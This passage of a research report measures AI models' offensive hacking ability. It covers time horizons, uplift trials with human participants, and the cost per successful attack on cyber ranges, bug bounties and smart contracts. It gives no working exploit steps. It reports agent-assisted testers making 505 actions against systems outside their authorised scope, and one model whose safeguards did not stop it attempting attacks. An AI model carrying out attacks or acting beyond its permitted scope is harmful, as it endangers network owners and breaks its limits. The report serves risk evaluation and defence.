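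This work led to a larger study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit whose formation Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

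The rise from six minutes to three hours in under a year mostly reflects changes in method. At one doubling every 5.7 months, eight months of progress would have raised a six-minute horizon to only about 16 minutes. The doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons, because an error that makes every human completion time too short by the same factor shortens every horizon by that factor without changing the doubling time.

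AISI's estimates also show rapid growth. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80 per cent time horizon on its narrow tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

These figures also depend on the token budget. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to 14, and made the past year's trend about 60 per cent steeper.

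A time horizon tells us more about an attacker's costs than a success rate does, because it shows how many hours of skilled labour a model might replace. It does not show how much it would cost to use the model for that work, or whether the task was a bottleneck in a real attack.

### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that even an accurate capability score covers only part of the risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will cause when it does. A benchmark identifies a hazard, such as a model that can write malicious software, and provides part of the frequency estimate by measuring how reliably the model performs.

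The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the model. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, attackers are more likely to adopt a model that cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

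Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that researchers have previously misjudged what attackers would adopt. A 2013 paper drew attention to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system misclassify them. The paper has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which attackers used mathematically optimised adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system.

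One case study tested chatbots as assistants to hackers. The researchers wrote 100 technical questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' techniques, and worded them neutrally, as a system administrator might. They put each question to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro five times. The models complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the questions. Claude answered 55 per cent correctly, GPT-4 52 per cent and Gemini 33 per cent. Stating the malicious purpose reduced compliance to between 64 and 81 per cent.

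Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, lower than these scores alone might suggest. The models rarely refused, and two of them were correct about half the time. A chatbot helped people learn known techniques faster, but it did not greatly reduce costs, allow attacks on a much larger scale, or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack.

The verdict depends on the researchers' judgement, because they measured compliance and accuracy but not cost, speed or adoption. The framework sets no weights for its factors, so another analyst could reach a different rating from the same scores. The questions also left out initial access and movement between machines, two stages where help might matter more.

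Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected the risk to grow if open-weight models became much more accurate or if tools automated the work that follows a break-in. Both developments are now well advanced. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the CAISI tests, and it completed "The Last Ones" once. After RAND's later test with agents, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that novices could now carry out offensive hacking. The assessment that chatbots posed a moderate risk in 2024 therefore cannot be assumed to hold for agents in 2026.

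Their criticism of the tests has held up better, because none of these newer results measures how many criminals use such models or what those criminals gain. Developers have begun to publish the kind of evidence these critics asked for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified real attackers' use of AI with the same MITRE catalogue. They challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques indicates how much risk he poses.

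### Cheap and early warnings

Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that broad testing can serve as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. AISI's results support this, since it recorded models moving from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to the first expert-level ones in 2025, before any model had completed "The Last Ones". An evaluator who waited for evidence of widespread criminal use would have missed this warning.

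The tests are also cheap to repeat on each new model. AISI paid an average of about $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of its 96 tasks would cost about $4,800.

A task that no model solves still puts a lower bound on the cost of a success. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so ten failures rule out success rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each run costs $85, an evaluator who spends $850 on ten failed runs can conclude, with the same confidence, that a success costs at least about $330 on average.

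For larger numbers of runs, *n* failures without a success rule out success rates above about 3/*n*. The lowest plausible cost per success is then about a third of what the evaluator spent. To show that a success costs more than $100,000, the evaluator would have to spend about $300,000 without a success. A small testing budget can therefore rule out only cheap attacks. The calculation assumes that attackers cannot get more out of the model than the evaluator did, for example with better prompts or longer runs.

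### Saturation and missing defenders

A test stops being informative when the strongest models solve nearly everything in it, which is called saturation. AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

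The range "The Last Ones" has become less useful for comparing the best models. Opus 5 performed about as well on it as the more specialised Mythos 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. A second range, "Cooling Tower", was still unsolved in April 2026, when Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI reported in May that the later version had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

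Harder tasks would again reveal differences between models, but they would not make the tests realistic. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built in a route to the end. AISI concludes that success on it shows a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

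Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to real systems. When AISI used AI models to search its own cloud research platform for configuration mistakes, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. However, the model had AISI's permission to search and did not have to hide from a security team.

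Detection could greatly reduce success rates. Suppose each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" carried a 5 per cent chance that a defender would notice and stop the attack. Only about 19 per cent of otherwise successful attempts would avoid being stopped (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). A model that solves the undefended range in 8 of 10 attempts would then succeed about 16 per cent of the time, and each success would take about five times as many attempts. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would let it measure this effect directly.

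## Controlled trials with human participants

An uplift trial can measure how long people take to carry out an attack with and without AI, which a model's own score on a hacking challenge does not. This matters because skilled labour is a large part of an attack's cost.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hacking trial that Meta ran to assess its Llama 3 405B model. Sixty-two employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on one challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model available as a chatbot. With the chatbot, non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge.

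Everyone in Meta's trial worked without AI for the first hour and could use what they had learned in the second, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues also mention that some participants sat through long answers so that observers would have the complete output, which would make the model look less helpful. Randomly assigning each participant to work either with or without AI removes the order problem.

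### RAND's trial with chatbots

In the trial that RAND ran for AISI, Aguirre and colleagues gave AI tools to a random half of the 157 participants. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains of differing difficulty, made up of challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Those with AI used chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

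On the easiest chain, the completion rate rose by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift on every task. They suggest that AI gave beginners some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Uplift of this kind would bring in new attackers without lowering the cost of the hardest phases.

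Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on. A criminal might persist longer than a volunteer, or choose a model that refuses less, and so could get more uplift than RAND observed.

### What an insignificant result means

Most of RAND's estimates were statistically insignificant, but this does not mean the uplift was zero. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and 38 per cent of those with AI finished, compared with 20 per cent of those without. The difference is the 18 points that RAND observed, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +38 points, which is compatible with both no effect and AI nearly tripling the completion rate.

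With groups of 40, a real uplift of 18 points would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. Researchers would need about 95 people per group to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, which is as small as the rise among technical participants, would take about 1,100 per group. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants in total.

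The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If both estimates were as imprecise as in this example, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about ±28 points. RAND therefore reports "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

Results on the harder chains are weak evidence about the size of any uplift, because both groups' completion rates were close to zero. If none of 40 people with AI finishes, the true completion rate could still be about 7 per cent. That is one success in 14 attempts, which might be enough for a gang attacking rich targets even though it would be a poor test score.

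*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting each effect with its confidence interval and calling the evidence "suggestive" or "strong" instead of significant or insignificant. It also proposes a stricter threshold for new claims about AI's effects, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if AI had no effect.)

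Reporting intervals works well for safety decisions because developers can see how large an uplift the trial failed to rule out. The stricter threshold is less suitable because, although it reduces false alarms, researchers would need about 70 per cent more participants to detect the same uplift equally often. Without them, a trial would be more likely to miss a real danger.

Even in a large trial, control participants who secretly use AI can also hide uplift. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect more of this cheating than in drug trials, because control patients can rarely obtain the drug, while anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If a quarter of the control group cheated and gained as much from AI as the group given it, a true uplift of 18 points would appear as 13.5.

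### Time saved and time spent

RAND's speed figures, 2.2 times faster for novices and 1.4 times for technical participants, cover only people who finished a challenge. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI comparable at the start, but AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in each group may not be comparable. Even a much larger trial would give a biased estimate of the time saved if it counted only finishers.

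Comparing average times only among participants who finish can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose four of 20 novices finish without AI, in two hours each. With AI, four equally good novices finish in one hour each, and four weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in three. Finishers average two hours in both groups, so AI appears to save no time, although it halved the time of the best novices and let others succeed. The comparison can also overstate the time saved if repeated refusals make slow participants give up, because only the fast ones remain in the average.

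An attacker also has to pay for the hours of people who fail. Suppose one in five participants in each group finishes, and the rest work the full eight hours. If AI cuts the finishers' average time from 4.4 hours to 2, they are 2.2 times faster, the same speedup as RAND's novices had. But the labour per completed attack falls by only 7 per cent, from 36.4 hours to 34.

Wan and colleagues used a better measure in the Meta trial. They plotted the share of all started phases that participants completed within a given number of minutes, so unfinished phases counted too. Some bias remains, because AI can also affect who reaches the later phases.

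### The same challenges with agents

In RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and stepped in only when a process froze. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same target, so some of the times and fees may be lower than a fresh attempt would require.

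The models in RAND's re-test were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents. A novice with a chatbot has to describe the problem, run the suggested commands, interpret the errors and decide what to ask next, and may get stuck at any of these steps. An agent does most of this itself. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in biology, where novices using models often scored lower than the same models working alone. Because RAND's re-test changed both the models and how they were used, it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. To find out, researchers could give the same model to one group as a chatbot and to another as an agent.

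RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, when the newest models in it were more than nine months old. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown about fourfold in that time. The re-test is now out of date too, since newer models have solved Zero Energy. Biology trials also go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better.

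A model can change during a trial. A researcher working on a hacking study told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests after an update. Participants who joined after such an update would use a different version from those who joined before it. Researchers can avoid this if the developer lets them use one fixed version for the whole study.

Results from a group without AI stay useful for longer than results from a group with it, because people's unaided skills change slowly. Researchers can therefore do what RAND did in its re-test: run each new agent on the old challenges and compare its results with those of people who have already attempted them. This takes hours instead of months, but it doesn't measure what a person and an agent can do together.

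### Skilled testers with an agent

A newer trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured that combination. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which a client authorises testers to attack a system and report its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical simulated company network, and had to break into its public-facing part before they could reach its internal sections.

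All 40 participants broke into the public-facing part. Thirteen of the 20 with AI went on to breach the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 if the pairing is ignored. A trial with 40 people can therefore be enough to detect a large effect.

Participants with AI also averaged 15.3 confirmed security findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. However, a participant working without AI had the highest score.

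Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a human. It made 22 findings, but it kept working on one application in the public-facing part of the network and never reached the internal part. Of the 13 participants who reached the internal network with AI, 12 did so through a different application. One of those 12 had told the agent to switch after it stalled on the first application, so human direction clearly helped in that case. But the researchers report only one run without a human, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95 per cent. That run is weak evidence that the agent needed a person, especially since RAND's agents, with a different model and different tasks, needed almost no help.

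The agent also had disadvantages. Participants with AI took 505 actions against targets they did not have permission to test, compared with 8 for those without AI. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505. A criminal would not be bound by such limits, but each stray action could give a defender another chance to notice him.

Reviewers also rejected about a quarter of the AI group's findings, compared with a fifth for the others. A criminal would have to check the findings himself or risk wasting time on access that doesn't work.

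### Who gains most

RAND's trial suggested that AI helps weaker attackers more, and a smaller study offers some support for this. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested how much "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who depend on tools made by others, benefit from code written by mid-2025 models. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, each divided into steps. Those given the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

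Che and colleagues also compared the two groups task by task. They estimated a 59 per cent chance that a participant with the code would outperform one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The interval, 46 to 72 per cent, includes 50. An average over only eight tasks is imprecise, so the evidence that the benefit extends to other tasks is weaker than the 0.88 figure suggests.

On average, weaker performers closed 47 per cent of their gap to the best ones. Part of this could be regression to the mean. If researchers identify weak performers by their scores without AI, some of those people will have had a bad attempt and would have improved anyway.

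Competition results point in the other direction. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

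Skill with AI may explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that participants who rated themselves more expert with AI succeeded in 62 per cent of their episodes with it, compared with 27 per cent for those with little expertise. Many in the more expert group were also good hackers, so the effects of the two skills are hard to separate.

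### From trial results to the cost of an attack

Trials usually report completion rates and times, but the same data can yield a cost. Let *H* be the average number of hours that participants work, including those who fail, *w* the hourly wage, *F* the average AI fee and *p* the completion rate. Then

cost per completed attack = (*Hw* + *F*) / *p*.

This is the expected cost per success from the earlier sections, with human labour added to the price of running the model.

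Yu and colleagues report enough data to try the calculation, although they do not do it themselves. They paid each participant about $150 for the eight hours, and the AI fees came to about 5 per cent of that, or $7.50. The table illustrates the calculation by treating this payment as the wage and a breach of the internal network as a completed attack. Its last column reflects only uncertainty in the completion rate.

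| | Cost per attempt | Completion rate | Cost per completed attack | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $150 | 15% | $1,000 | $400 to $4,700 |
| With AI | $157.50 | 65% | $242 | $190 to $390 |

AI adds 5 per cent to the cost of an attempt but cuts the cost of a success by about three quarters. If a breach were worth $500, an attacker would lose money without AI but profit with it. Experienced testers would normally earn far more than $150 a day, but a higher wage would raise the costs with and without AI by nearly the same proportion.

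The size of the saving is much less certain than its direction. The group without AI had only three successes, so its cost per success is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. Researchers need enough successes in both groups to measure a fall in cost precisely, and these are difficult to get when few people can complete the attack without AI.

Dividing by the completion rate also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, as if the attacker hired a different tester at random each time. Suppose instead that the same three testers out of 20 would succeed every time. A gang that had already found one of them would pay $150 per attack without AI and $157.50 with it, so AI would save the gang nothing. Attackers who cannot recruit or recognise good hackers would get the fourfold saving. A trial could distinguish these cases by having each participant attack several networks.

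For the calculation to work, trials would have to record every participant's hours and fees, including those of participants who fail or give up. Averages can be misleading here too. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, individual participants used between 44 million and 1.5 billion tokens. Researchers would also need a realistic wage for each skill level and the cost of any other tools or infrastructure.

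Timing each phase separately would show which phases are bottlenecks and whether AI speeds them up. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing future measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

The completion rate should also reflect the chance of being caught. RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need them, although these tests would be harder and more expensive to build. In the illustration, if defenders stopped half of the successful attacks in each group, the cost per success would double in both groups and the ratio would stay the same. If they stopped half of the attacks made with AI but only a fifth of the others, because agents leave more traces, the cost would rise to $485 with AI and $1,250 without it. AI would then cut the cost per success by about 60 per cent instead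 of about 75 per cent.

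## What a successful attack costs when AI models run it

When a model runs an attack by itself, the computing bill shows how much each attempt cost. Dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed gives the expected cost per success. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed that evaluators report this figure alongside the success rate, because many attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once.

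### From a success rate to a price

Irregular reported results for a leading model on two of its own challenges. One depended on the misuse of a cryptographic scheme. The other required the model to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. The first four rows of the table are Irregular's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
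|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost per run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Budget for a 50% chance of success | $156 | $683 |
| Budget for a 95% chance of success | $667 | $2,853 |

Let *N* be the average number of runs an attacker needs to succeed. He always pays for the first run. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and he then needs another *N* runs on average, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. If a run costs *c* on average, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. For the cryptography challenge, that is about 59 runs at $3.81 each, or $224.

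The cost of a single success can differ widely from the average. The chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent after 41 runs of the cryptography challenge and 95 per cent after 175. An attacker who spends $224, the average cost of a success, has only a 63 per cent chance of succeeding. Someone who needs one success would have to budget about three times the average for a 95 per cent chance, while a gang that expects hundreds of successes can expect to pay close to the average for each.

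Failed runs account for over 99 per cent of the $965 spent per success on the network challenge. A successful run cost an average of $7.15, because the model stops when it reaches the goal. A failed run could continue for up to 1,000 steps, ten times the limit on the other challenge. If every success came within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who abandoned each run at $10 would pay at most $240 per success. That assumption is generous, since $7.15 is an average and some successes may have cost more than $10, but it shows how an evaluator's stopping rule can inflate the cost. AISI suggests calculating the figure at several budget levels to reduce this risk.

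If a model never solves a task, its cost per success can't be calculated directly. But *n* failures rule out success rates above about 3/*n*, so a success probably costs at least a third of what the evaluator spent. Irregular contrasts a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that evaluators abandon after $2. By this estimate, the average cost per success is at least about $3,300 for the first task, but the $2 spent on the second only sets a minimum of about 67 cents.

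Irregular also takes a model's failure on every attempt as a sign that the task is probably beyond its ability, but a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time still has about a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 attempts in a row.

### When defenders notice a failure

The formula *c*/*p* assumes that a failure costs the attacker only the price of the run. Suppose instead that each failed run has a 10 per cent chance of closing the target, because the defenders notice the attempt and fix the weakness. If *q* is that chance, the probability *S* of ever succeeding against the target satisfies *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*, so

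*S* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

At the cryptography challenge's success rate of 1.7 per cent, *S* is about 15 per cent. A spy who wants that particular network would fail about 85 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited budget.

A criminal who is detected at one company can move on to another, and would go through an average of 6.8 targets per success. If moving cost nothing, he would still pay $224 per success, since each run has the same chance of working against any target. But if choosing each target and preparing the attack costs $500, a success costs about $3,600. Without detection, he would prepare only one target and pay $724.

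Detection also makes a reliable model more valuable. A model that succeeds half the time at $100 a run has an expected cost of $200 per success, barely below the less reliable model's $224. With the same risk of detection and the same $500 of preparation, however, it needs only 1.1 targets per success and costs about $750, roughly a fifth as much as the less reliable model. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate and the cost per run separately, so that others can add detection to the calculation.

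Detection matters much less when the attacker can work away from the target. He can have a model search his own copy of a program for flaws and approach a victim only with a finished exploit. The model may fail thousands of times along the way, which costs him money but alerts nobody. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers value one that works reliably. For one browser flaw, Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

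### Bug bounties as a price

To compare an attack's cost with its return, evaluators need a dollar value for each success. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) took these values from bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay people who report security flaws. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 such flaws, for which organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485 each. Eight AI agents then had up to three attempts at each task. The tasks were to find a flaw, exploit one that the researchers described, or repair one.

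Finding flaws was the hardest task. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, found flaws in 12.5 per cent of the tasks, for bounties worth $3,720. The same program with the smaller o4-mini repaired 90 per cent of the flaws, worth $14,422. The largest single bounty was worth more than that. If a repair earns the same bounty as a report, the agent must have missed the largest one, and it would have collected less than a third of the money on offer despite repairing 90 per cent of the flaws.

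Zhang and colleagues also state that agents completed $69,508 worth of repairs. That figure is the sum for all eight agents, so it can include the same bounty up to eight times. No single agent earned more than $14,422.

The token bill for the o3 agent's search was $123. The paper describes its costs as "per task", which could mean each of the 40 tasks or the whole set. If the $123 covers the whole set, the agent made a profit, spending about $25 per flaw and earning an average bounty of $744. If it covers one task, the agent spent $4,920 in total and lost money. The limits on the researchers' agents suggest that it covers the whole set. Their GPT-4.1 agent could make 50 model calls per attempt, with at most 8,192 tokens in and out. At the model's 2025 prices, three attempts at a task would cost no more than about $12, but the agent's listed cost for the search is $44.

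A bounty is what an honest researcher would be paid for finding a flaw, but a criminal could make far more from it or nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave out the harm an attacker could do by exploiting a flaw, which they consider harder to quantify.

### Stealing from smart contracts

Researchers can price attacks on smart contracts more directly. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold and transfer digital money without human approval, so a flaw can let an attacker take the money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had an hour to attack a contract on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and the researchers valued what it took at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

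Ten models with eight tries per contract together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models may have learned about some of the real attacks on these contracts in training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million.

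GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting a contract called FPC. Opus 4.5 exploited the same contract but took $3.5 million, because it also drained other pools of money with the same weakness. A pass-or-fail test would have scored the two models equally.

In the same example, two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of the value in the newer set of contracts, which shows how much a total in dollars can depend on a few rich targets. Xiao and colleagues also found that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complex the code was. They report that models' total revenue doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but a model can double its total by solving one more contract if that contract holds millions.

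Cheng and colleagues repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported since the start of that year. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. The researchers estimated the doubling time since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months. With only 12 contracts, the exact rate is less certain than the ranking. The update reports the revenue but not the cost of the runs.

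Even with those costs included, the benchmark could not show that attacks would be profitable, because its designers chose contracts they already knew to be vulnerable. A real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that turn out not to be. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on contracts with no known flaws. They selected 2,849 from 9.4 million recent contracts using a few simple conditions, such as having at least $1,000 available to trade. GPT-5 examined each one once, in simulation, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract.

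The search cost $3,476 and found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694. Per success, that is a cost of $1,738, revenue of $1,847 and a profit of $109. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500, less than the cost of the search, so missing either flaw would have meant a loss. The long-run success rate is also hard to estimate from two successes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the cost per success runs from about $480 to $14,400.

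Timing mattered as much as the model's skill. A few months earlier, when the contract held the most money, the larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000. A real attacker found the smaller flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000. The experiment establishes that an autonomous search could roughly cover its computing costs in late 2025, using a model that is now more than a year old.

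Xiao and colleagues expected the cost to fall sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70 per cent, so they infer that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same budget. This holds for an attacker who already knows which contracts are vulnerable. In the search, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, so making the successful runs cheaper would barely reduce the total cost. Choosing targets better would help much more. A filter that removed half of the contracts without losing either flaw would have cut the cost per success to $869 and raised the profit on each to $978.

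### Searching widely used software

Anthropic has published the cost of searching much more important software for flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings.

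The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers say that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The expected cost depends on what the attacker counts as a success. It is close to $20,000 if the attacker needs a flaw as serious as that one, but about $500 if any finding will do, assuming there were 40 findings.

Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, and found several important flaws. They thought one of these, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years, would be difficult to turn into a working attack, so the price of finding a flaw is only part of the price of an attack. Mythos Preview took half a day and under $1,000 to turn a different flaw, which was already public, into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

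A more expensive model can make each success cheaper. In an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, from the time of Mythos Preview's release, says the model's price per token was five times as high. If both models made the same number of attempts and used similar numbers of tokens, each exploit cost about one-eighteenth as much with Mythos Preview.

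### Comparison with human labour

Bowley used AISI's results to ask whether Mythos Preview was cheaper than a human expert. From the cost of Opus 4.6 runs on the simulated network "The Last Ones", he estimated that a Mythos Preview run cost about $880. The model had completed 3 of 10 attempts, so a success would take three or four runs and cost $2,900 to $3,500. An expert needing 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625 at UK rates of $125 to $190 an hour. Bowley concluded that the expert was cheaper, more reliable and at least as quick.

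The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of the human expert's cost. AISI has also put the time at about 20 hours, which would raise the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800 and remove his cost advantage. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed on the first attempt, but divided the model's cost by its success rate. If the expert succeeded only half the time, his cost per success would double. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, just 3 of 20 experienced testers working without AI reached the internal network in eight hours.

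Prices then fell quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, lists Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40. At that price, Bowley's $880 run would cost less than $352. If 6 in 10 runs succeeded, as they did with a later version of Mythos Preview, each success would cost less than $590, well below Bowley's lowest figure for a human.

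In April, writing exploits already cost far less with AI models than with human experts. Expert penetration testers told Carlini and colleagues that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Two 40-hour weeks at Bowley's rates cost between $10,000 and $15,200, while the Linux exploit cost less than $1,000, although the testers may have had other exploits in mind. The difference is even larger on easier work, where RAND's agents solved a whole set of challenges for under $20.

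Bowley used the rates of professionals with legitimate employers. A criminal who works for himself or hires in a low-wage country may value an hour of work at far less than $125. At $20 an hour, the 14-hour job would cost $280, and the newest model would have no clear price advantage, though it could still save him from finding someone with the skill.

### Cost reporting in system cards

When Irregular proposed its measure, developers usually reported success rates with little or no attention to cost. Irregular knew of two notable exceptions, both in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the average cost of all trials and of successful trials on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software flaws. Readers could use these figures to work out the expected cost per success. OpenAI's update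 to the card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges directly.

Researchers outside the companies have also begun to consider cost. ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test of browser exploits, lists each model's cost beside its score. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) observe that evaluations of security agents still commonly measure peak attacking ability under generous budgets. They argue for also measuring economic efficiency, and for testing defensive work in the same way. Their results suggest that extra computing helps defenders who investigate alerts less than it helps attackers, because investigating alerts depends more on disciplined use of tools. Cheaper computing may therefore help attackers more than these defenders.

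A system card can show that one model hacks better than another without showing which is cheaper to use. The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, states that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and three other tests. To compare costs, a reader would need the number of runs, the number of successes and the total spending for each task. Irregular also recommends publishing token counts, so readers can update the cost when prices change.

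### Why an attacker's cost may differ

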